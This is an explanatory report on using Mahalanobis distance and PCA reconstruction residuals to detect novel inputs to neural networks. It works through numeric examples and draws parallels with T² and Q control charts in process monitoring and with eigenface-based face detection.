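# Mahalanobis distance and reconstruction residual as joint tests for novel inputs to neural networks

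## What the two tests measure

Novelty detection is the task of recognising inputs unlike the data used to train a neural network. A classifier assigns every input to one of its classes, so if its classes are animals and vehicles, it will label a photograph of a house number as one or the other, often with high confidence. Researchers call such inputs out-of-distribution (OOD) and have proposed dozens of ways to detect them. Two of the simplest, the Mahalanobis distance (introduced in 1936) and the squared residual of a principal component analysis, come from classical statistics. Both measure how far the network's intermediate values for an input lie from those produced by the training data.

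An input is familiar if it comes from the distribution that supplied the training data, and novel otherwise. Some novel inputs are harder to detect than others. For a network that classifies dog breeds, a fox is near-novel because it closely resembles the training classes, and a chest X-ray is far-novel.

### Features and the directions in which they vary

Each layer of a neural network turns one list of numbers into another. The list produced by a chosen layer is the input's feature vector, and its entries are the features. Most detectors use the penultimate layer, the last one before the class scores. *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) studies an image classifier with 1,024 features per image. Each image is then a point in a space with 1,024 axes, and the training set is a cloud of such points. The example below has only three features, which are enough to show how the tests work.

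The centre of the cloud is the mean, $\mu$, the average of all the training feature vectors. The variance of a feature is the average of its squared deviations from the mean, and the square root of the variance is the standard deviation, the usual size of a deviation. The covariance of two features is the average product of their deviations. It is positive when the two tend to rise and fall together. The covariance matrix $\Sigma$ is a square table with the variances on its diagonal and the covariances everywhere else. For $N$ training inputs with feature vectors $z_1, \dots, z_N$ it is

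$$\Sigma = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(z_i-\mu)(z_i-\mu)^\top .$$

Covariances matter because they tilt the cloud. When two features rise and fall together, the cloud forms a long, thin ellipse along the diagonal. An input with one feature high and the other low may lie well off the ellipse even if each value is ordinary on its own.

Principal component analysis (PCA) removes the tilt by rotating the axes. The first new axis points along the direction in which the cloud varies most, and each later axis points along the direction of greatest variance at right angles to all earlier ones, giving $d$ axes for $d$ features. Coordinates along different new axes have zero covariance. The variance along each axis is its eigenvalue, and by convention $\lambda_1 \geq \lambda_2 \geq \dots \geq \lambda_d$. The first $k$ directions span the principal subspace. The analyst chooses $k$; Krumpl, Avenhaus and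 Possegger (2026) keep 512 directions for almost every network and dataset they try in *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection*.

The three features in the example have mean zero and variances of 9, 4 and 0.01 (standard deviations of 3, 2 and 0.1). They have no covariance, so the principal axes are the feature axes. The first two span the principal subspace, a plane that holds 99.9% of the total variance. The data cloud is shaped roughly like an oval dinner plate.

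### Three ways to measure a deviation

Take a new input with feature vector $z$, and let $y_i$ be its coordinate along the $i$-th principal direction, counted from the mean. The full Mahalanobis distance, in its squared form, is

$$M^2 = (z-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu) = \sum_{i=1}^{d}\frac{y_i^2}{\lambda_i}.$$

The sum on the right is the easier one to read. In each direction, divide the deviation by the standard deviation, square the result, and add up. A deviation of 3 along the first axis of the plate adds 1 to the sum, and the same deviation along the third axis adds 900. (Some papers take the square root at the end. The squared form is simpler here because its terms add.)

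The in-subspace distance stops the same sum after the first $k$ directions:

$$T^2 = \sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{y_i^2}{\lambda_i}.$$

It measures how unusual the input is within the principal subspace, and it is blind to everything outside.

For the residual, reconstruct the feature vector from its first $k$ coordinates alone and subtract the reconstruction from the original. The leftover vector is the residual. (The word has nothing to do with the residual connections inside many networks.) Its squared length is

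$$Q = \sum_{i=k+1}^{d} y_i^2 = \lVert z-\mu\rVert^2 - \sum_{i=1}^{k} y_i^2 .$$

The second form is Pythagoras' theorem. As Krumpl and colleagues note, it gives the residual without any need to work out the discarded directions.

Unlike the other two quantities, $Q$ is not divided by an eigenvalue, so it treats all the discarded directions alike. This only changes the scale when there is one discarded direction, but when there are several, it can hide deviations that are large relative to a direction's variance. Suppose the plate had a fourth direction with variance 0.0001. A deviation of 0.05 along it would be five standard deviations and would add 25 to the full distance, but only 0.0025 to the squared residual.

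Three points show how the measures differ.

| Point | Features | In-subspace distance | Squared residual | Full distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (12, 0, 0) | 16 | 0 | 16 |
| B | (0, 0, 0.5) | 0 | 0.25 | 25 |
| C | (3, 2, 0.05) | 2 | 0.0025 | 2.25 |

Point A lies in the plane of the plate, four standard deviations from the centre and well past the rim. Point B is half a unit directly above the centre, which is five times the usual thickness. Point C is one standard deviation out along each of the first two axes and half a standard deviation along the third. Euclidean distance gives a quite different ranking, with B nearest to the mean at 0.5, followed by C at 3.6 and A at 12.

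### Where to set the limit

Using a distance as a test requires a limit above which an input is flagged as novel. If the features follow a Gaussian distribution (the bell curve extended to several dimensions), this limit can be looked up in a chi-squared table. The terms $y_i^2/\lambda_i$ are then independent, and each is the square of a standard Gaussian variable. The sum of $k$ such squares follows a chi-squared distribution with $k$ degrees of freedom. In the example, $k$ is 2 for the in-subspace distance and 3 for the full distance.

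With 2 degrees of freedom, the chance that a familiar input's squared distance exceeds a limit $t$ is $e^{-t/2}$. Setting this chance to 1% gives $t = 9.21$. The squared residual in the example is 0.01 times a chi-squared variable with 1 degree of freedom, whose 1% limit is 6.63, so the limit for the squared residual is about 0.066. When there are several discarded directions with unequal variances, no standard table gives the limit, and practitioners approximate it. A real classifier has many classes, and most detectors fit one Gaussian per class and use the distance to the nearest, but the arithmetic for each class is the same.

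With these limits, point A fails the in-subspace test because its value of 16 exceeds the limit of 9.21, but it passes the residual test with a residual of zero. Point B passes the in-subspace test and fails the residual test. Krumpl and colleagues find both kinds of deviation in practice, with some novel images falling outside the subspace and others lying inside it at an unusual position.

C passes both tests comfortably, so neither can detect a novel input that lands there. Rejecting it would require an in-subspace limit below 2, which would also reject about 37% of familiar inputs, or a residual limit below 0.0025, which would also reject about 62%. The network has computed features for this input that are common among familiar inputs. Only different features, from another layer or another network, could distinguish it from them.

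All these limits assume Gaussian features, and that assumption can fail badly for real networks. Rippel, Mertens and Merhof (2020), in *Modeling the Distribution of Normal Data in Pre-Trained Deep Features*, tested the chi-squared limit on photographs of manufactured goods, with and without defects. They fitted a Gaussian to the features that EfficientNet, a family of image classifiers, produced for defect-free images, and set the limit so that 0.3% of defect-free images should exceed it. When they enlarged the training set with altered copies of its images, 13.5% of defect-free test images exceeded the limit on the smallest EfficientNet and 44.7% on a larger version. Without the copies, 99.8% exceeded it on the smallest network.

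A shortage of data explains much of this. Rippel and colleagues point out that the covariance estimate is stable only when the training inputs far outnumber the features, and that the matrix has no inverse when there are fewer inputs than features. They pull the estimate towards a spherical covariance to keep it usable. But more data would not solve the problem in every network. Müller and Hein had over a million training images and still found, in several models, far more extreme feature values than expected under a Gaussian.

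The table limit is especially fragile when there are many features. For 1,024 Gaussian features, the full distance of a familiar input averages 1,024 with a standard deviation of only about 45, and the 1% limit is roughly 1,132. If a familiar input at the average distance deviates 6% further from the mean, its distance rises to about 1,150, which is over the limit. A modest departure from the Gaussian distribution is therefore enough to raise the false alarm rate well above the nominal 1%.

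Instead of taking the limit from a table, one can compute and sort the distances of familiar inputs that were not used to fit the mean and covariance. These inputs must be held out because the ones used to fit the covariance matrix tend to lie closer to the fitted cloud than new ones do. For a false-alarm rate of $\alpha$ and $N$ held-out inputs, *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) sets the limit at the $\lceil(1-\alpha)(N+1)\rceil$-th smallest distance, where the brackets mean rounding up. With 999 inputs and $\alpha = 1\%$, this is the 990th. A new familiar input then stays within the limit with probability at least 99%, whatever the shape of the distribution, provided that the new input and the held-out ones are independent draws from the same source. A 1% limit requires at least 99 held-out inputs, and the guarantee does not extend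 to novel inputs.

### AUROC and FPR95

Papers on novelty detection usually set the threshold so that the detector accepts 95% of familiar inputs, then report the share of novel inputs it also accepts. This is FPR95, the false positive rate at a true positive rate of 95%, and lower is better. The other standard figure, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), needs no threshold. It is the probability that a detector scores a random novel input as more novel than a random familiar one, so 100% is perfect and 50% is chance. *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* (2020) computes it as the share of all pairs of one familiar and one novel input that the detector ranks in the right order, counting each tie as half.

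Suppose A, B and C are the only novel inputs, and the familiar inputs are Gaussian. On the in-subspace distance, A outscores practically every familiar input, C outscores 63% of them, and B, whose distance is zero, outscores none. The AUROC is the average of the three, 54%. The residual's AUROC is 46%, worse than chance, because A scores zero and C outscores only 38% of familiar inputs. At the limits that accept 95% of familiar inputs (5.99 for the distance and 0.038 for the residual), each test accepts two of the three novel inputs, so its FPR95 is 67%.

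In practice, a detector can have both a high AUROC and a high FPR95. In *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, Liang, Li and Srikant (2017) measured a common baseline that scores an image by the network's confidence in its top class. On a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and tested against crops from another photograph collection, the baseline had an AUROC of 95.3% but an FPR95 of 34.7%, meaning it accepted 34.7% of the novel images. On a network trained on the hundred classes of CIFAR-100 and tested against images of pure noise, the AUROC was 81.8% and the FPR95 was 95.4%, slightly worse than the 95% expected from a detector that accepts 95% of all images at random.

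Even a sound FPR95 applies only to the novel inputs used to measure it. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023), in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, tested ODIN, the method that Liang and colleagues proposed to replace the baseline, with one limit, set to accept 95% of CIFAR-10. ODIN missed 4.3% of the novel images from one collection, 11.4% from a second and 50.9% from a third, which consisted of house numbers. The researchers advise setting a single limit, on familiar data or on a separate validation set, and keeping it for every test. They also show that AUROC doesn't measure the gap between familiar and novel scores, which is the room available for placing a limit. If a detector orders every pair correctly, its AUROC is 100% whether that gap is wide or almost zero. In the experiment with manufactured goods, too, better ranking did not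 mean a more reliable limit. The larger EfficientNet had the higher AUROC, 97.1% against 93.2%, but the chi-squared limit failed worse on it.

Papers define false positives differently, so two columns headed FPR95 may hold different quantities. Liang and colleagues count familiar inputs as the positive class, so their false positive is a novel input that the detector accepts. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues found that other papers count novel inputs as positive, which makes a false positive a familiar input that the detector rejects. Rippel and colleagues define the false positive rate as the share of good products that the detector flags. In this report, FPR95 always means the share of novel inputs that the detector accepts.

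### One distance or two

In the example, the full distance has a 1% limit of 11.34. A scores 16 and B scores 25, so a single test flags both. C scores 2.25 and passes. On the three points, the full distance has an AUROC of 83% and an FPR95 of 33%, far better than either separate test.

Running the two tests separately and rejecting any input that fails either one also flags A and B. But this requires setting two limits, and since each test has a 1% false alarm rate, the combined rate is almost 2%. The pair also misses some inputs that the full distance flags. A point at (8.4, 0, 0.24) is somewhat unusual in both respects and passes each separate test, but scores 13.6 on the full distance. Conversely, the pair flags some inputs that the full distance misses, such as (0, 0, 0.3), which fails the residual test but scores only 9 on the full distance. For Gaussian features with known variances,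 though, separating the tests has no obvious advantage.

Ignoring the low-variance directions can also make detection worse. When Rippel and colleagues removed the directions that held the last 1% of the variance, the AUROC on their best layer fell from 96.7% to 93.4%. When they kept only those directions, it was 96.1%, so on their images the low-variance directions carried nearly all of the useful signal. The full Mahalanobis distance weights these directions properly if their variances are known. The reason to separate the two tests is that the variances have to be estimated, and the full distance divides by the smallest eigenvalues, which are estimated least reliably from a finite training set.

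## Factory control charts with two limits

Factory engineers struggled with badly estimated small variances long before anyone applied these tests to neural networks. *A New Approach to Multivariate Statistical Process Control* (Yamanaka, Namba and colleagues, 2024) describes a Japanese wastewater plant that records about a thousand variables every minute. Many readings rise and fall together because they respond to the same pumps, valves and weather. Some eigenvalues of the covariance matrix are then close to zero, and the matrix may have no usable inverse, as Mu and Venkatasubramanian (2003) note in *PCA with Efficient Statistical Testing Method for Process Monitoring*. Engineers usually use PCA to split the readings into a part captured by the leading components and a residual, and monitor each separately.

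A control chart plots one number for each new set of readings, and a point above the limit counts as an alarm. Process engineers run one chart for T², the in-subspace distance, and another for Q, the squared residual, which many papers call the squared prediction error (SPE). The feature vector here is the list of sensor readings, each scaled to mean zero and variance one.

The T² chart is the older of the two. Harold Hotelling introduced multivariate charts to quality control in 1947, using bombsight tests as his example. Jackson and Mudholkar (1979) added a test for the residual of a single observation. Nomikos and MacGregor (1995), in *Multivariate SPC Charts for Monitoring Batch Processes*, extended the PCA approach to batch production, where each sensor records a curve over the course of each batch. Both charts remain in routine use, and the manual for JMP, a commercial statistics package,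 gives their formulas in *Statistical Details for Monitoring Statistics* (2026).

### A fault for each chart

Take a pump with one sensor for its speed and one for the flow of water, and suppose that the two readings have a correlation of 0.95. Yamanaka and colleagues work out the PCA of two such variables. The principal directions are the sum and the difference of the readings, and for a positive correlation $r$ the eigenvalues are $1+r$ and $1-r$, here 1.95 and 0.05. If the principal subspace consists of the first direction only, and $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the scaled readings, then

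$$T^2=\frac{(x_1+x_2)^2}{2\times 1.95},\qquad Q=\frac{(x_1-x_2)^2}{2}.$$

For Gaussian readings the 1% limits are 6.63 for T² and 0.05 × 6.63 = 0.33 for Q.

Suppose a faulty controller drives the pump four standard deviations above its usual speed, and the flow rises by as much. T² is 16.4 and Q is zero. Speed and flow still rise together as usual, but by far too much. Now suppose a filter clogs, and the pump runs one standard deviation faster than usual while the flow is one standard deviation below average. T² is zero and Q is 2, six times its limit. Separate charts for speed and flow would miss the clogged filter, because a reading one standard deviation from the mean is ordinary.

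A broken sensor usually shows up on the Q chart as well. If the flow sensor reads three standard deviations too high while the pump runs normally, T² is only 2.3 but Q is 4.5. Alcala and Qin (2008), in *Reconstruction-based Contribution for Process Monitoring*, simulated faults of this kind in a process with six sensors driven by three hidden variables. In each of 2,000 trials, they added an error of random size to one randomly chosen sensor. Q detected 78.4% of the faults and T² detected 25.7%. But Wang and Jiang, in *Fault Reconstruction Approach in Principal Component Subspace*, point out that some process and sensor faults leave the correlations intact, and only T² can detect those.

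### The limit for T²

The chi-squared limit for T² assumes that the mean and the eigenvalues are known exactly. With $n$ training observations and $k$ principal directions, engineers allow for the estimation error by using the F-distribution:

$$T^2_\alpha=\frac{k(n+1)(n-1)}{n(n-k)}\,F_\alpha(k,\,n-k).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the false-alarm rate, and $F_\alpha(k, n-k)$ is the value that an F-distributed variable with $k$ and $n-k$ degrees of freedom exceeds with probability $\alpha$. For $k=2$ and $\alpha=1\%$, the limit is 13.3 with 20 training observations, 9.85 with 100 and 9.27 with 1,000. It approaches the chi-squared value of 9.21 as the training set grows. An engineer who used 9.21 with only 20 training observations would get several times as many false alarms as intended.

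The formula assumes that the coordinates along the principal directions are jointly Gaussian and that the observations are independent. The first assumption is fairly mild because each coordinate is a weighted sum of many sensor readings. Capezza, Centofanti and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Multivariate Functional Control Chart*, appeal to the central limit theorem, by which sums of many separate influences tend towards a Gaussian. This argument fails when one non-Gaussian influence moves most of the sensors at once, such as when an operator switches a plant to a different setting.

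### The limit for Q

For Q, which has no standard table, Jackson and Mudholkar's approximation rests on the fact that some power of Q, written $h_0$, is close to Gaussian. One finds the limit for the Gaussian variable and then undoes the power:

$$Q_\alpha=\theta_1\left[\frac{c_\alpha\sqrt{2\theta_2h_0^2}}{\theta_1}+1+\frac{\theta_2h_0(h_0-1)}{\theta_1^2}\right]^{1/h_0},$$

$$\theta_i=\sum_{j=k+1}^{d}\lambda_j^{\,i}\quad(i=1,2,3),\qquad h_0=1-\frac{2\theta_1\theta_3}{3\theta_2^2}.$$

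The $\lambda_j$ are the eigenvalues, $d$ is the number of sensors, and $c_\alpha$ is the value that a standard Gaussian variable exceeds with probability $\alpha$. $\theta_1$ is the total variance in the discarded directions, and $\theta_2$ and $\theta_3$ are the sums of the squares and cubes of the eigenvalues for those directions.

As an example, take five sensors with eigenvalues 2.8, 1.5, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1, and keep the first two directions. Then

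- $\theta_1=0.4+0.2+0.1=0.7$
- $\theta_2=0.16+0.04+0.01=0.21$
- $\theta_3=0.064+0.008+0.001=0.073$
- $h_0=1-\dfrac{2\times0.7\times0.073}{3\times0.21^2}=0.2275$

For a 1% limit, $c_\alpha$ is 2.326. The bracket comes to 0.490 + 1 − 0.075 = 1.415, and raising it to the power 1/0.2275 and multiplying by 0.7 gives a limit of 3.22. Alcala and Qin use a simpler approximation, which treats Q as $\theta_2/\theta_1$ times a chi-squared variable with $\theta_1^2/\theta_2$ degrees of freedom and gives a limit of 2.99. The exact value for these eigenvalues is close to 3.1, so either formula is accurate enough.

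Both formulas for Q assume Gaussian residuals. They also treat the eigenvalues as known, so they don't depend on the number of training observations. Jackson and Mudholkar considered this reasonable for many quality-control applications, where a factory has long records of normal production. With a short record, the limit tends to be too low because PCA discards the directions with the least variance in the training sample, and new observations vary more along those directions.

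Mu and Venkatasubramanian counted false alarms in 1,000 normal observations from a small simulated process with Gaussian noise. At the 1% limits, T² gave 4 alarms and Q gave 6, against an expected 10 each. At the 5% limits, the counts were 36 and 43, against an expected 50. They then ran the Tennessee Eastman process, a widely used simulation of a chemical plant, for 36 hours of normal operation, or 720 observations. T² exceeded its 5% limit 20 times and Q exceeded its own 54 times, against an expected 36 each. These deviations are all small compared with those Rippel and colleagues found in pre-trained image networks, where the nominal false-alarm rate was wrong by a factor of 45 or more.

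Faulty observations in the training data cause a different error by inflating the estimated variances, which raises the limits and lets later faults go undetected. Capezza and colleagues studied this in simulations based on spot welding in car factories, with outliers in 5% of the training data. When the outliers affected individual sensor curves, all the competing charts lost detection power as the outliers became more extreme, even one that used outlier-resistant estimates of the mean and covariance. Their own chart, which first replaces suspect curves with values predicted from the others, was almost unaffected. Their procedure also fits the PCA model on one part of the training data and sets the limits on the rest, for the reason given earlier for held-out inputs.

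### Two alarms or one

The standard rule raises an alarm if either statistic exceeds its limit. If each test has a false-alarm rate of 1% and the two are independent, a normal observation passes both with probability 0.99², and the joint false-alarm rate is

$$1-0.99^2=1.99\%.$$

At a joint rate of 1.99%, a plant that takes a reading every three minutes gets nearly ten false alarms a day, instead of the five it would get at 1%. The two tests are independent for Gaussian data with known variances, because the coordinates inside the principal subspace are then independent of those outside it. For other data, the coordinates are uncorrelated but may still tend to be extreme at the same time. If they do, the joint rate falls below 1.99%, though never below 1%.

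Capezza and colleagues bring the joint rate back to a chosen $\alpha$ by running each test at $1-\sqrt{1-\alpha}$, the Šidák correction. For a joint rate of 1%, each test runs at 0.501%. In the example with five sensors, this raises the chi-squared limit for T² from 9.21 to 10.59 and the limit for Q from 3.22 to 3.77.

Yue and Qin (2001), in *Reconstruction-based fault identification using a combined index*, proposed a single chart instead. Their index divides each statistic by its own limit and adds the results:

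$$\varphi=\frac{Q}{Q_\alpha}+\frac{T^2}{T^2_\alpha}.$$

The division puts the two statistics on a common scale. Some later detectors multiply their two scores instead. The index has its own limit, which Alcala and Qin approximate with a scaled chi-squared distribution, as they do for Q. For the five sensors, the 1% limit is about 1.40.

The index is close to a full Mahalanobis distance. Multiplying it by $T^2_\alpha$ gives $T^2 + Q/c$, where $c = Q_\alpha/T^2_\alpha$ is 0.35 in the example. This is the full distance with the three smallest eigenvalues, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1, all replaced by 0.35. The replacement avoids dividing by a tiny, badly estimated eigenvalue, but a deviation along the last direction contributes less than a third of what it would in the full distance.

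The combined chart is more sensitive than separate charts to faults that moderately disturb both statistics, but less sensitive to faults that move only one. An observation at 80% of each limit passes both separate tests, but its index is 1.6 and the combined chart flags it. An observation with T² at 1.2 times its limit and Q at a tenth of its limit has an index of 1.3 and passes the combined chart. When both methods have an overall false-alarm rate of 1%, a deviation entirely within the principal subspace must reach 1.40 times the ordinary T² limit to trigger the combined chart, but only 1.15 times to trigger the separate charts with the Šidák correction.

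In Alcala and Qin's simulation, the combined index detected slightly fewer sensor faults than Q alone (76.5% against 78.4%), but it was more useful for finding the faulty sensor. For each sensor, their method calculates how far the index would fall if that sensor's reading were replaced with the value that minimizes the index. It then selects the sensor with the largest fall. Among the faults that Q had detected, the method identified the right sensor in 90.9% of cases when applied to Q and in 97.9% when applied to the combined index.

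Yamanaka and colleagues prefer a combined index because T² and Q are both just fault indicators to a plant operator, and having to tell them apart makes the display harder to understand. But they average the two ratios and set the limit at 1, which is the same as setting the limit of Yue and Qin's index at 2. For the five sensors, this would lower the false-alarm rate to below 0.1%, but more faults would go unnoticed, and T² on its own could reach almost twice its limit without an alarm.

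### Plants with several operating modes

Everything so far assumes a single Gaussian, but many plants have several normal states, or modes, each with its own mean and covariance. *Monitoring multimode processes* (Zhang, Zhou and Chen, 2020) lists changes of raw material, product specification and maintenance among the causes of multiple modes.

Suppose a sensor reads around −5 in one mode and +5 in the other, with a standard deviation of 1 in each. If the plant spends half its time in each mode, the overall mean is 0 and the overall variance is 26. A reading of 0 then has a distance of 0, even though it is five standard deviations from the mean of either mode. An error of +3 in the second mode gives a reading of 8 and a squared distance of 64/26 = 2.5, far below the limit of 6.63. With the second mode's own mean and variance, the squared distance is 9, which exceeds the limit.

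Liu and Liu (2019), in *Multi-PCA based Fault Detection Model Combined with Prior knowledge of HVAC*, measured the effect in a real building. They used six temperature and flow readings from a central air-conditioning plant in Singapore. The data had three modes, depending on how many chillers and pumps were running and whether people were at work. They added an error of about 1 °C to one temperature sensor and applied the combined index to 1,032 readings. A single PCA model flagged 7.36% of them. When they fitted a separate model to each mode and compared each reading with the closest one, the share rose to 98.16%. For a slow drift of 2.5 °C, it rose from 10.76% to 69.28%. The fitted limit for Q was 1.04 in one mode, 1.30 in another and 0.14 in the third, so a residual that is normal with two chillers running can be far outside the limit with only one.

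Separate models work only if the software picks the right one. In the test with the constant error, Liu and Liu's matching step assigned 1,013 of the 1,032 readings to the model for the third mode, which flagged all 1,013. In the drift test, it assigned only 800 to that model. This may be partly because a drifting sensor changes the readings that determine the match.

The engineer also needs training data from every mode. According to Zhang and colleagues, the usual methods have to be retrained from scratch, using all the old data, when a new mode appears. They propose updating a single PCA model instead, with a penalty for moving the principal directions that mattered most in earlier modes. This works only if the modes resemble each other. Another approach transforms the readings so that all modes look alike, for instance by scaling each observation by its nearest neighbours in the training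 data. However, a suitable transformation is hard to find for a complex plant.

Some plants have no fixed list of modes. The state of a wastewater plant depends on temperature and storm water, and Yamanaka and colleagues conclude that it has no single definition of normal. In a two-month trial, they refitted their models every two weeks on the latest two weeks of data. Refitting lets the models follow the seasons, but a fault that develops slowly enough can become part of the data that define normal operation.

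### A fault that neither chart detects

For decades, the standard charts have failed to detect one fault in the Tennessee Eastman simulation, a sudden change in the temperature of a raw material called the D feed. No sensor measures that temperature, so the fault shows only through its effects on the rest of the plant. *Optimising Kernel-based Multivariate Statistical Process Control* (Duma, Jorry and colleagues, 2025) compares ordinary charts with a non-linear version on this fault and on an easier one, a change in the ratio of two other feeds.

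The researchers score a chart by one minus the average of the proportion of normal observations below the limit and the proportion of faulty observations above it. A perfect chart scores 0, and a chart that never raises an alarm scores 0.5. The ordinary charts detected the easy fault, but on the D feed fault their score stayed at 0.5 however many principal directions the researchers kept. The PCA model was a poor summary of this plant, since the first two directions accounted for only about 20% of the variance of the 52 variables.

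The non-linear version applies PCA to a table of similarities between observations instead of to the readings themselves, which lets it follow curved relationships between sensors. (Other versions of the charts use autoencoders, neural networks trained to reproduce their input, for the same purpose.) A function called a kernel gives each pair of observations a similarity that falls as the distance between them grows, and the kernel width sets how quickly it falls. With one width for all variables, the score on the D feed fault remained near 0.5. Duma and colleagues then gave every variable its own width and adjusted the widths automatically, in fewer than 300 steps and at most four minutes on a laptop. The resulting T² chart detected the fault.

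But the adjustment requires examples of the fault, because it chooses the widths that best separate normal from faulty observations. Duma and colleagues name this requirement as the method's main limitation; the ordinary charts need only normal data. They also tried charts tuned on the two faults against two others, and the charts caught both, though the harder one less convincingly. However, the new faults were similar to the old ones; the harder one, for example, was a random fluctuation in the same D feed temperature. The experiment therefore gives little idea of how the charts would respond to a fault unlike any in the tuning data.

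Mu and Venkatasubramanian had detected the D feed fault in 2003 without any faulty examples, in their own simulation with 16 of the plant's variables. They kept PCA and its two subspaces but summed the deviations over successive observations. Random fluctuations largely cancel in the sum, while a small persistent shift keeps adding to it. Their method raised no false alarm in 36 hours of normal operation and detected the fault 61 observations after it began, a delay of about three hours. It needs a long series of readings from the same plant, and no such series is available when the input is a single photograph.

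## Face detection with one likelihood built from two distances

Early face detectors worked on single photographs, and many relied on the residual alone. In 1991, Turk and Pentland applied PCA to photographs of faces and called the principal directions eigenfaces. The average face plus a weighted sum of a few eigenfaces reproduces most faces fairly well and most other things badly, so a large residual for one region of a photograph suggests that the region is not a face.

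The feature vector here is the list of pixel brightnesses in a small window, not the output of a neural network. A window of 20 by 30 pixels, for instance, gives 600 values. The detector moves the window across the photograph one pixel at a time and scores it at every position. It then repeats the search on shrunken copies of the photograph, so that larger faces fit the window.

Moghaddam and Pentland (1995), in *Probabilistic Visual Learning for Object Detection*, showed that a Gaussian likelihood can be built from two distances, the residual and the distance within the principal subspace. They called the residual the distance from feature space (DFFS) and the other the distance in feature space (DIFS), using "feature space" to mean the principal subspace.

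Their patent, *Detection, recognition and coding of complex objects using probabilistic eigenspace analysis*, describes patterns that the residual alone misses because they lie inside the principal subspace but far from where the training images cluster. The average face plus any weighted sum of eigenfaces has a residual of zero, but with extreme enough weights it no longer resembles a face. Point A on the plate, four standard deviations out with a residual of zero, is such a pattern.

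### Splitting the full distance

A Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ gives a window with feature vector $z$ the likelihood

$$P(z)=\frac{\exp\left(-\tfrac12 M^2\right)}{(2\pi)^{d/2}\,|\Sigma|^{1/2}},$$

where $M^2$ is the full Mahalanobis distance and $|\Sigma|$ is the determinant of $\Sigma$, the product of all the eigenvalues. The denominator is the same for every window, so the likelihood depends only on $M^2$. Written as a sum over the principal directions and cut after the first $k$, the distance is

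$$M^2=\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{y_i^2}{\lambda_i}+\sum_{i=k+1}^{d}\frac{y_i^2}{\lambda_i}.$$

The first sum is the in-subspace distance T², which needs only the $k$ largest eigenvalues. The second needs all the others. Moghaddam and Pentland replace every eigenvalue in the second sum with a single constant, $\rho$. The constant comes out of the sum, and what remains is the squared residual:

$$\hat M^2=T^2+\frac{1}{\rho}\sum_{i=k+1}^{d}y_i^2=T^2+\frac{Q}{\rho}.$$

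The exponential of a sum is a product, so the estimated likelihood has two factors:

$$\hat P(z)=\frac{\exp\left(-\tfrac12T^2\right)}{(2\pi)^{k/2}\prod_{i=1}^{k}\lambda_i^{1/2}}\times\frac{\exp\left(-\tfrac{Q}{2\rho}\right)}{(2\pi\rho)^{(d-k)/2}}.$$

The first factor is the exact density of the coordinates inside the principal subspace. The second is the density of a Gaussian with the same variance, $\rho$, in every discarded direction. A detector that uses only the residual drops the first factor and so treats all positions inside the subspace as equally likely.

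### The best value of ρ

Moghaddam and Pentland choose the $\rho$ that brings the estimated density as close as possible to the true one. They measure closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of $\ln(P/\hat P)$ over inputs drawn from the true distribution, which is zero when the two densities agree and positive otherwise. The terms for the first $k$ directions cancel. Since the average of $y_i^2$ is $\lambda_i$, the rest comes to

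$$J(\rho)=\frac12\sum_{i=k+1}^{d}\left[\frac{\lambda_i}{\rho}-1+\ln\frac{\rho}{\lambda_i}\right].$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\sum_{i=k+1}^{d}\left(\frac1\rho-\frac{\lambda_i}{\rho^2}\right)=0,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \rho=\frac{1}{d-k}\sum_{i=k+1}^{d}\lambda_i .$$

The best $\rho$ is the mean of the discarded eigenvalues, which also leaves the average score for familiar inputs unchanged. For these inputs, the mean of Q is the sum of the discarded eigenvalues, so the mean of Q/ρ is $d-k$, the same as for the terms it replaces.

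For the five sensors in the factory example, the discarded eigenvalues of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1 give a $\rho$ of 0.233. Yue and Qin's combined index has the same form but divides the residual by 0.35, which comes from the two control limits. The likelihood therefore gives the residual about 1.5 times as much weight as the index does.

Moghaddam points out in *Principal Manifolds and Probabilistic Subspaces for Visual Recognition* that the same $\rho$ is also the maximum-likelihood noise variance in probabilistic PCA, a model by Tipping and Bishop. The model represents each observation as a linear combination of $k$ hidden variables plus noise that is equally strong in every direction.

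### Why split the distance at all

With exact eigenvalues, the full distance would be the better score, because $\hat M^2$ only approximates it. In practice the eigenvalues are estimates, and an error in a small one can change the distance greatly. Point B, at (0, 0, 0.5), has a full distance of 25 with the true third variance of 0.01. If the variance estimated from the training sample is 0.04, the distance falls to 6.25, below the limit of 11.34, and the test misses B. If the estimate is 0.001, the ordinary point (0, 0, 0.15), one and a half standard deviations from the centre, scores 22.5 and raises a false alarm.

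Splitting helps by averaging the estimated eigenvalues over many discarded directions. It doesn't help with the plate, which has only one, so $\rho$ is that direction's estimated eigenvalue, error included. Suppose instead that the plate had five thin directions, all with a true variance of 0.01, and the estimates were 0.04, 0.005, 0.003, 0.001 and 0.001. The full distance would still lead to both mistakes, each in a different direction. The mean of the estimates is 0.01, so the split distance is 25 for a deviation of 0.5 and 2.25 for one of 0.15, whichever thin direction they follow. The 1% limit for seven directions is 18.5, so the test correctly rejects the first deviation and accepts the second.

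Real estimates don't average out so neatly, but the problem does occur in practice. Jiang, Mandal and Kot (2008), in *Eigenfeature Regularization and Extraction in Face Recognition*, note that new training images can easily make some very small eigenvalues several times larger. They also say that as more principal directions are added, the accuracy of a face recognizer that uses the Mahalanobis distance rises sharply and then falls sharply, until it is much worse than with plain Euclidean distance.

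With very few training images, the full distance is undefined, because it divides by each estimated eigenvalue and some of them are zero. Moghaddam, Wahid and Pentland (1998), in *Beyond Eigenfaces*, used the likelihood for recognition by modelling the pixel-by-pixel difference between two photographs of the same person. They had 74 such differences, each with on the order of 10,000 pixels, so at most 74 of the estimated eigenvalues could be above zero.

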